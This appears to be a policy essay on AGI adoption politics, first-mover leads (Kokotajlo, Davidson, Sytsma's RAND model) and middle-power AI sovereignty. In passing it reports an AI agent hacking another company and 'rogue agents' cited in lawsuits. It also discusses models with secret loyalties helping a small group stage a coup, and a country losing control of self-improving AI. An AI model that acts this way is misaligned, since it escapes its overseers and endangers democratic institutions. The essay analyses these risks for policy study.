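Governments reacted very differently to the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and closed its last reactors in 1990. France, which had little oil or gas of its own and a state-owned utility committed to nuclear power, still got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors in 1990. An accident seems to harm a technology most when its costs are already rising and people have a good alternative. Coal and gas could replace a cancelled reactor fairly cheaply. If AGI did much of a country's work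 at a fraction of the cost of labour, giving it up would be much more expensive.

A government could stop AI faster than it could close a fleet of reactors, as the three-week suspension of Fable 5 showed. An accident would therefore be most likely to stall adoption early in a takeoff, before many businesses depended on AGI. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, and several states now cite rogue agents in their lawsuits, but developers kept releasing stronger models that autumn. Nobody died in the incident, so it doesn't show how voters would react to a disaster like Chernobyl.

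### What pushes adoption forward

Competition between firms may be the strongest pressure to adopt AGI quickly. Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 for work that costs it $90, of which $60 is labour. If a competitor uses AGI to halve its labour costs, it can charge $80 and earn $20, twice the old profit. If the first firm matches that price without using AGI, it loses $10 on every job, even if its staff, managers and regular clients prefer the old way of working.

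This also explains why resistance inside a single firm rarely lasts. The dockworkers' contract covers all the big container ports from Maine to Texas, and a therapy law covers every practice in its state. But a union that won a similar ban at only one accounting firm might bankrupt its employer. Office work can also cross borders easily, so even a national rule might fail unless it limited what customers could buy from abroad.

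Investors also put pressure on firms and politicians. Shareholders who have paid for data centres want customers to use them, and boards compare a company's costs with those of competitors that have adopted AI. Olson's theory applies to small groups that stand to gain a lot as well as to those that stand to lose a lot. In 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. Opponents of AGI could face a few very rich companies that care as much about the outcome as any union.

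Government purchases can speed adoption too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Once a tax office relies on a system, its managers have reason to oppose a ban. Cautious businesses may also feel safer buying a product that has passed government security checks. But procurement can slow adoption if an agency takes so long to approve a model that it is obsolete by the time staff can use it.

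Fear of a foreign rival has roughly the effect Acemoglu and Robinson would predict. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report, even though most Americans think AI development is moving too fast. He has also warned states not to regulate AI, but state legislators have kept passing laws, many of them about children, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The argument about China seems to influence national leaders more than officials who mainly hear from parents.

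Many people also adopt AI without asking anyone, which helps explain why workers report more use than firms do. A union can bargain over software that an employer buys, but it can't easily stop an employee from pasting a report into a chatbot on a phone. People who already depend on AI could also oppose later restrictions. But this kind of adoption rarely leads a firm to reorganise, and it stops where the work needs access to company systems or a legally valid signature.

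### Who has the strongest systems first

The politics of adoption also affects who could abuse AGI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and many other people to stay quiet, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader wouldn't need their consent.

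If each conspirator independently has a 2% chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 200 conspirators has a 0.98^200 chance of staying secret, or under 2%. A plot with ten people and many obedient AI systems has about an 82% chance. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a democracy is less protected when a plot needs fewer people's cooperation.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to that person. Developers could build secret loyalties into models that others then deploy in the army or government. Or a few people at a company or agency could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Of the three, exclusive access depends most directly on how AGI spreads. During a takeoff,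 a few months of exclusive access could give an executive the equivalent of years of expert work that nobody outside the company or agency could match.

Slow adoption can make this worse because it slows some organizations more than others. Licensing rules, union contracts and procurement procedures restrict hospitals, courts and ordinary agencies, but they hardly affect a developer's use of its own models. Staged release and secret security work can widen the gap. If a president's staff had thousands of AI agents drafting orders and looking for legal loopholes, while judges and congressional investigators still read every document themselves, the orders could take effect before anyone had checked them.

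Acemoglu and Robinson's logic also applies differently to AGI than to railways. The Russian aristocracy feared that industry would strengthen other people, but AGI might strengthen whoever controls it, so a ruler could adopt it quickly inside the government while restricting it everywhere else. Public concern about safety would make those restrictions easier to defend, and some of them might be warranted.

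Spreading powerful AI widely could keep one group from using exclusive access to stage a coup, but it would also give the technology to criminals and terrorists, and safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Among millions of users, it would take only one who wanted to cause a pandemic. Wide access also might not restore the balance of power, because a government with ten thousand times as much compute as its critics would have a far larger AI workforce even if everyone could download the same model.

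Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing capabilities with several independent institutions, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and prohibiting them from helping with coups. A government could give legislators, courts and outside auditors hosted access to the same models as the executive, at about the same time. A few thousand known users would add much less misuse risk than a public release, and the provider could record what they did.

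With hosted access, though, the developer could switch off the system or read the requests, and the executive might be able to order it to do either. An investigator using an AI system to look for evidence against a president would need some assurance that the president's staff couldn't see the requests. A law could guarantee access and confidentiality, but the courts would have to enforce it quickly. The most important institutions may be safer running the model on their own secure computers, even though every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

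## When a head start fades and when it grows

A country that gets AGI first could gain a large advantage over other countries, but only until they caught up, as they usually did with earlier technologies. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in an English mill, left anyway and within a year had developed the first viable cotton-spinning mill in the United States. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) points out that people without that kind of experience struggled. A lead in a complicated technology can therefore last a while, until someone with the know-how moves to another country.

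AGI might break this pattern because it could help extend the lead it created. It could do AI research, and the income from its work could pay for more chips. If either effect is strong enough, the leader could advance faster than anyone can copy it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual name for this worry, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination", whether or not it chose to. In the classic scenario, one project's AI improves itself too quickly for anyone else to respond. Critics answered that progress would be gradual and spread over many projects, so no single project could get far enough ahead.

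The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could gain such an advantage even if progress were gradual. Since the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress has sometimes been enough for one great power to defeat the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would. Technology companies already have leads of that length. The leading project would only have to keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30% or more.

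Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A stock of secret discoveries gives a shorter lead when everyone discovers things faster. Suppose a company has 300 secret discoveries and its competitors make 100 discoveries a year, so they would need three years to catch up. If their pace rises tenfold, they would need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secrets.

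Kokotajlo compares the leader and follower to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. The delay shrinks if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, just as published discoveries would help both leader and follower. So the leader can keep its lead, measured in time, only if it produces a large part of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage.

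### When AI does the research

One company could gain that large a share through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that such an explosion could happen, and expects AI systems to do most AI research within a few years. It also warns that an explosion could erode the checks on power between states.

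*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the argument that such a lead would be permanent. Once AI does all the research, each competitor's pace of progress depends only on how good its best AI is at research. The leader has the best AI, so it progresses fastest and the gap can only grow.

That conclusion is too strong. If the follower's AI goes through the same stages four months behind, it will have its own explosion four months after the leader's. The gap in capability would become enormous for a while, then close if the leader's progress slowed near some limit. For the advantage to last, the leader would have to use the interval to do something the follower couldn't undo, such as buying up most of the world's chips or sabotaging the follower's project.

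*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the leader might not get even that far. Very advanced AI might defeat a rival that had only today's models, but perhaps not one whose AI was only slightly worse. A rival could also steal the weights. These are good reasons to doubt a decisive advantage while progress is steady, but during an explosion a rival only a few months behind could be very far behind in capability.

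### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing until it produces nearly all of the world's output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country could do this. It couldn't under ordinary exponential growth. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 2% a year, it stays eight times the size.

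AGI could change this because a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts at size 2 and another at size 1, and *k* is 0.01 with time in years. After 25 years they have reached 4 and 1.3, so the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one. After 45 years they have reached 20 and 1.8, and it is 11 times the size. The equation gives infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit.

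Trade makes this harder for one country to achieve. If countries trade freely, their economies grow together, and a United States with 25% of world output would lose ground to a trading bloc with the other 75%. The leader or its bloc therefore needs more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks this is plausible. The United States and its allies are already above half, and a relative gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take the United States alone to about 70%.

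No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if output then doubled every year, the leading country would make up the loss in less than two years, so its threat to stop trading might be enough to get it very good terms.

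The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that knowledge spreads to other countries. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. AGI may make such adoption easier, since it needs factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the leading country. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, a German manufacturer, which would then build the new robots in Germany.

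The US government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income and help Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely such effort is one by the United States and its allies, who would extend today's export controls to try to outgrow authoritarian countries as a bloc. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try.

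A bloc that tried this would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 can exclude the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent such a split, and a single country's government could forbid one. A temporary lead might also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth and the rest goes into space.

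In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings has a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion when the monopoly ended. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have $1.7 trillion. Davidson has since become less sceptical that a company could overtake the rest of the world, because its AI might be far better than the first AGI by the time it started building.

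### Would copying speed up too?

All of this depends on how quickly followers can copy the leader. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent during a takeoff, because the people and institutions involved would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, a copy that took two years to make would be 200 years behind at today's rate of progress. Leaks might even become rarer, since spies would have few human researchers to recruit if AI did nearly all the research.

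But the followers would have AI too, and could use it to study the leader's products, which would reach them sooner if the whole economy moved faster. Copying is also easier than inventing, so if AI makes invention a hundred times faster, there is no obvious reason it would speed up copying by less.

The two arguments assume different kinds of followers. Suppose a human team needs two years to copy a product, and the leader's technology is advancing a hundred times faster than normal.

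| What the follower uses to copy | Speed-up | Time to copy | The leader's progress meanwhile, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers only | None | 2 years | 200 |
| AI several months behind the leader's | 10 times | 2.4 months | 20 |
| AI as good as the leader's | 100 times | 1 week | 2 |

The tenfold speed-up in the middle row is a guess, but it shows why access to the leader's best AI matters so much. Followers with that access can nearly keep up, while those using their own slightly older AI may not. Competing American companies would have good reasons to sell access abroad, even to customers who would use it to copy other American products. A single company that dominated AI, or a government that controlled all the AI companies, would have more reason to refuse.

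### Sytsma's model of a lead

Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models both how a head start could fade and how it could grow. In the model, a leading bloc and a following bloc use AGI to produce goods. A first-mover advantage is a temporary lead. It becomes a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening it until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance. The term refers only to income, and Sytsma stresses that it doesn't imply the ability to coerce anybody.

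The model uses three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, compares how good their technology is, the deployment gap, Δz, compares how much work they have AI doing, and the hardware gap, Δh, compares their capacity to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means a twofold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. For example, if the leader has nine AI workers for every person and the follower has one, and each AI worker is as productive as a person, the leader has ten units of labour per person and the follower has two, a fivefold deployment gap.

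The gaps change each year at these rates:

*change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)*

*change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)*

*change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's initial advantages, which last for a few months or years and then fade. Δy is the income gap. If investment responds quickly, Δy equals Δx + Δz when hardware is plentiful and Δx + Δh when it is scarce. The other symbols describe the feedback:

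| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if followers catch up, positive if AI improves itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
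| μ | How much extra income leads to extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the gap, the logarithm of the lead halves in about five years, so a fourfold lead becomes a twofold one. If λx is positive, a larger gap grows faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. Within the ranges in the table, any positive λx eventually makes the lead grow. A negative λx doesn't guarantee that the lead fades.

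### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the deployment gap is 1. Each year, experience from using AI adds β to the technology gap, while imitation removes a share of that gap equal to λx without its minus sign. The two balance when the technology gap reaches β divided by that share. Better technology then adds ρ times this amount to the deployment gap every year. If that is more than the deployment gap loses by fading, the lead grows. Multiplying out gives the condition for growth:

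*βρ > λx λz*

Both λs are negative, so their product is positive. The leader uses AI more, learns from that use, improves the AI and so uses it even more. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can make the lead grow even though each gap would fade on its own.

If hardware is scarce, wanting to use more AI doesn't help, because the leader can only deploy as much as its hardware can run. The loop then has to go through income. A hardware gap of 1 allows more deployment, which supports a technology gap of the same size as before. The income gap is the sum of the two, and a share μ of it goes into more hardware each year. The lead grows if this exceeds what the hardware gap loses by fading:

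*βμ > λx (λh + μ)*

Sytsma chose values for several scenarios to illustrate these possibilities. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much from use and followers catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", followers also catch up quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from use. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. The table shows whether each scenario meets each of the two conditions.

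| Scenario | Values | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | All λs −0.25, β 0.05, ρ 0.1, μ 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 < 0.06: fades |
| Development flywheel | All λs −0.2, β 0.9, ρ 0.9, μ 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04: grows | 0.09 > 0.02: grows |
| Stable gap | All λs −0.15, β 0.2, ρ 0.4, μ 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225: grows | 0.01 < 0.015: fades |

The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, a deployment gap of 1 would support a technology gap of 1.33, which would add 0.53 a year to the deployment gap while fading removed only 0.15. With scarce hardware, the same technology gap makes the income gap 2.33, but only a twentieth of that becomes new hardware, which adds 0.12 a year, less than the 0.15 that fading removes.

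The shortage slows the loop because income turns into data centres much more slowly than better AI turns into wider use. But the lead fades slowly, with a half-life of about 32 years, so it looks almost permanent over Sytsma's 20-year period. A fairly small increase in μ, from 0.05 to about 0.065, would make the lead grow instead. The leader could achieve this by putting more of its extra income into hardware.

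A hardware shortage can therefore protect the follower when the leader can't build data centres quickly. But it can also leave the follower behind if the leader reinvests enough to keep buying capacity that the follower can't afford. Slow investment elsewhere in the economy matters less. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment there only delays the growth of the income gap. It doesn't change whether the lead grows, because the loop between technology and deployment continues.

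This also means a follower could match the leader's best model and still fall behind economically. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. DeepSeek's efficient methods narrowed the gap in capability, but they didn't give China more data centres or get more firms to use AI. Ding's theory about broad adoption leads to a similar conclusion through different reasoning.

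### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with either fast or slow investment. A bloc that held the strongest possible advantage for the first 24 months could build about a sevenfold lead in technology before the advantage began to fade.

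Sytsma counted how many leads grew to a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that gap. If it then spent 10% of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's annual output.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast / slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast / slow investment |
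|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the feedback favoured the leader but the gap stayed below a hundredfold. On average, the leader's income in these runs was only about 30% higher after 20 years, which is too small a gap to call decisive. A longer head start hardly changed how many leads faded, because the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows. It did make extreme gaps more common, because the head start mostly determines how large a growing lead becomes in 20 years.

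Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, involved self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in another 80, and the development flywheel alone did so in two. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because hardware shortages soon limit deployment, and the lead can then grow only through reinvestment. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

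These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so a hundredfold gap in half of the runs doesn't mean the real chance is one in two. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs started with self-improving AI. All of those diverge. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, the lead faded in a little over half, and only about 5% reached a hundredfold gap.

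Someone who thought self-improving AI was much less likely could get a very different answer from the same simulations. If 10% of runs had a positive λx and everything else stayed the same, only about 13% of all runs would reach a hundredfold gap, and self-improving AI would account for about 60% of those instead of 96%. The simulations are therefore much more useful for working out what follows from self-improvement than for estimating how likely it is.

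The upper limit of 0.50 is also largely a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that better software doubles effective compute about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. The calculation was

*λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4*

where *m* is how many times faster progress becomes when AI does the research, *s* is the share of software progress that matters for economic quality, and *θ* is the share of the leader's gain that followers fail to copy. With *m* at 4, *s* at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.25, the result is about 0.53. If followers copied 90% of the gain instead of 75%, it would be 0.21. The dispute about leaks is a dispute about *θ*, so the model doesn't settle it.

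This calculation probably also exaggerates the largest leads. It estimates the steady rate at which the gap would grow if only the leader had automated research, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap, so a gap of 4 grows four times as fast as a gap of 1.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the two forces separately. In its model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research, which speeds up as its AI improves, and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. This spread closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader's better research added 6 points to the gap every month and the spread of knowledge closed 10% of the gap, the gap would stop growing at 60 points. It would keep growing only if the leader's monthly gain also kept growing. Sytsma combines the two forces in λx, so a reader can't tell which is stronger or why. In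 a footnote, Sytsma accepts that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would stop growing at a very large but finite gap.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to get hardware, for example by restricting its supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

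| Policy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI was improving itself, even strong denial usually failed, and where it failed it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average, because restrictions on hardware and deployment don't remove the main cause of the growth. Without self-improvement, the lead depends on a chain of learning, income and investment, which the follower can interrupt at several points. Where strong denial failed in these cases, it still delayed the hundredfold gap by 6.9 years.

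Part of this contrast comes from how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial reduces λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50 in the self-improving runs, so most of them would still have a positive λx after the policy. About 12% of the positive range lies below 0.06, which is close to the 11.5% of cases where strong denial worked. A policy that stopped the leader's automated research might do much better, but it is hard to think of one that a follower could impose from outside, short of sabotage or an agreement. The results without self-improvement are also based on only about 80 runs.

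Acting earlier helped, particularly against self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about 25% of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that weaker action early is better than stronger action late, but this fits the self-improving cases better than the others. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and even at a fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

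A government also wouldn't know λx. It would see a rival's income or models pulling ahead, which might be a first-mover advantage that will soon fade. Sytsma suggests watching how quickly the rival deploys AI, how much of its gains it reinvests in hardware and how much its models improve from use. For self-improvement, a better sign would be how much of the leader's research its own AI does. But this research happens inside companies, so a rival government may learn about it late.

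### Workers, trade and war

In the model, AGI can replace all human labour, including manual work, which goes well beyond the usual definition of AGI. If robots lag behind AI software, the leader will still need people and factories, many of them in the follower's territory. Sytsma worked out a version in which people and AI are imperfect substitutes. A lead could still become decisive in that version, but its size and timing would depend on how far each bloc had already replaced people with AI.

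In the model, the blocs don't buy each other's goods or AI services. Such trade could help either side. The follower could become much richer by using the leader's AI, even while its share of world output shrank. If its income tripled while the leader's rose 300-fold, it would lose a great deal of relative power, but its people might be much better off. Trade would also give the follower products to copy. But if the leader could use its new income to buy the follower's factories or materials, trade might speed up the divergence.

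In the model, the follower can respond only by economic means. A real government that expected to become a hundred times poorer than its rival might turn to sabotage or war well before then, or form an alliance with other excluded states. It might also have nuclear weapons. The American economy is already far more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, and the United States still can't dictate to North Korea. So a decisive economic advantage might give the leader a decisive strategic one only if the leader also found a way to defeat nuclear deterrence.

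Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI does what its operators want. This assumption matters most in the runs with self-improving AI, which produce nearly all of the hundredfold gaps, because rapid self-improvement would leave little time to test each new system before it helped build the next. A leading country that rushed to preserve its advantage could lose control of its AI. The country's measured income might still be enormous, but its government would no longer decide how to use that income.

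## Countries without a frontier developer

Sytsma's model has only a leading bloc and a following one, but most countries have no frontier developer and little prospect of getting one. Many of their governments now say they want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over how people build and use AI within their borders. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that "AI agency" is a better name, because most experts think complete self-sufficiency is unfeasible. These governments mainly want to avoid a dependence that others can exploit. The memo draws on a workshop held five days after Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models in June 2026. Foreign reactions to the order were less about what the models could do than about the American "kill switch", Washington's ability to cut off access.

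### What a country can buy, run, build or trade

Hosted access is the quickest way to begin, because the customer needs no data centre and pays only for what people use. In November 2026, OpenAI and Chile agreed to explore AI training for civil servants and help for start-ups. The agreement is non-binding and specifies no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

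Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three risks for countries that import AI. A provider could raise its prices or offer a worse version of the model, much as software companies do. It could ration supply when compute is scarce, or pretend that it is, as oil exporters have done with oil. Or the supply could stop altogether. Having several providers helps with the first two risks, though a country can't store AI the way it stores oil. No affordable measure removes the risk of a cutoff, but a government can run its most sensitive systems in secure domestic data centres and keep a weaker model from a reliable ally as a fallback.

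Open weights protect a country well against being cut off from foreign AI, because nobody can take them back once it has downloaded them. The country still has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and it depends on foreign companies for the next version. In November 2025, the government-backed programme AI Singapore released a model for Southeast Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen, having used American open-weight models for earlier versions. Beijing's proposed export licences could force the programme to switch suppliers again.

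A country can also train its own model. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold for very large models in Beijing's draft. Such a project gives a country skilled people and full control of the weights, but the model is well behind the frontier, and the Swiss still needed American chips. Leicht worries that governments will push officials and firms to use inferior national models, and will delay import deals because they believe their own project is about to catch up.

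The United Arab Emirates traded energy, money, land and political alignment for chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes a 2025 agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus and 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which the state-backed company G42 would keep 20%. Microsoft had bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024, with an American board seat. White House officials welcomed the purchase because it pushed G42 to unwind its ties with Huawei, according to War on the Rocks' *Data Centers Are the New Military Bases*.

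### Which uses need the frontier?

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance thinks that the success of national plans may depend on working out which uses need a frontier model and which need only a "good enough" one, and that many governments haven't done this.

The value of some uses of AI depends on beating someone else. A bank needs a model as good as its attackers', for example, while a translated school textbook stays just as accurate when another country gets a better translator. Leicht extends this reasoning to whole industries, and expects AI to make competition so tight that slightly worse systems could ruin them. High-frequency trading, where microseconds matter, is one example. Few industries are like that, and a hotel with a model six months out of date would probably survive, though a six-month delay would matter more during a takeoff.

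In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) base their advice on the speed of progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. If the premium is small, a country can rely on cheap models and concentrate on using them well. If the premium is large and progress is fast, the United States has the means and a strong reason to restrict access, and other countries need something to bargain with. Because governments can't know in advance which situation they will face, Winter-Levy and colleagues favour steps that help in most of them, above all finding leverage at chokepoints in the supply chain.

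Europe's most sensitive uses of AI are the hardest to provide for. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) suggests that military, intelligence and critical infrastructure systems probably need full European control. A weaker model is also most dangerous in these systems, and European models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. At present, Europe therefore has to either depend on foreign models for these uses or accept weaker ones that it controls.

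Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions can prepare for rapid change, and how it can promote international stability. The team would include specialists from frontier companies, perhaps paid several times the normal EU salary. It could consider investments of several hundred billion euros.

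The proposal leaves the answers to the report, which is reasonable for questions this large but takes time. Draghi's report took about a year. A year after it came out, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, found that the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of its recommendations. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, so at that pace AGI might arrive before most of the plan took effect.

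### A joint frontier model

Several middle powers could build a frontier model together. In the June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The ideal members would be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. The cost of $125 billion a year is less than half a percent of their combined output, but it is also less than a fifth of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on compute in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The American figure covers several competing companies and includes compute they rent to customers, so the joint project's spending would be closer to that of any single competitor than this comparison suggests.

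Leicht's project may face harder problems than funding. It would need around 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which the US government could refuse to export. Its engineers would also want American coding agents, which the developers could refuse to sell. Governments would have to commit their money irrevocably, with no clear plan for earning it back. Leicht expected the project's cost to rise by at least $100 billion if they took six months to decide, and those six months have almost passed. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, and would attempt it only if bargaining for access failed.

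*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is more optimistic. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, the 87 include people who moved to California long ago and may not want to return. The Blueprint also estimates that Europe and similar countries could probably pool enough compute to produce frontier AI within a few years. Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that no group of Western democracies could offer compute comparable to what Anthropic alone gets in the United States, including around a million Amazon chips for one project. Even the Blueprint accepts that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment. A coalition might therefore catch up with the best models and then fall behind within a year.

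### Would guaranteed access survive an order from Washington?

Leicht would rather have middle powers trade energy and data-centre sites for access to models. American developers are short of compute, so a country that could get a gigawatt data centre running within one to two years would have something to offer them. Cloud companies might pay for most of it. In return for the data centre, the developer would promise the country's firms the same models as American firms, at the same time. As of June, Leicht knew of no deal that included such a promise. The United Arab Emirates couldn't ask for one, because getting the chips was already contentious.

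Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries should make these deals with companies rather than the US government. A British technology agreement with Washington ran into trouble in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A developer with data centres in Britain would have a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. Forethought adds that countries could make a cutoff expensive, or at least less painful, by using so much frontier AI that developers can't afford to lose the customers, and by buying shares in the developers.

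The interviewer, Tom Reed, asked whether such a promise would mean much once Washington had a security concern. Leicht replied that the June order hadn't really broken the principle of equal access, because Americans had lost access to Fable 5 too. But the order targeted only foreigners, and applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). A developer with better identity checks than Anthropic's could have obeyed it by cutting off only foreigners. Developers already vet customers for their most dangerous models, so the next order could easily have that result.

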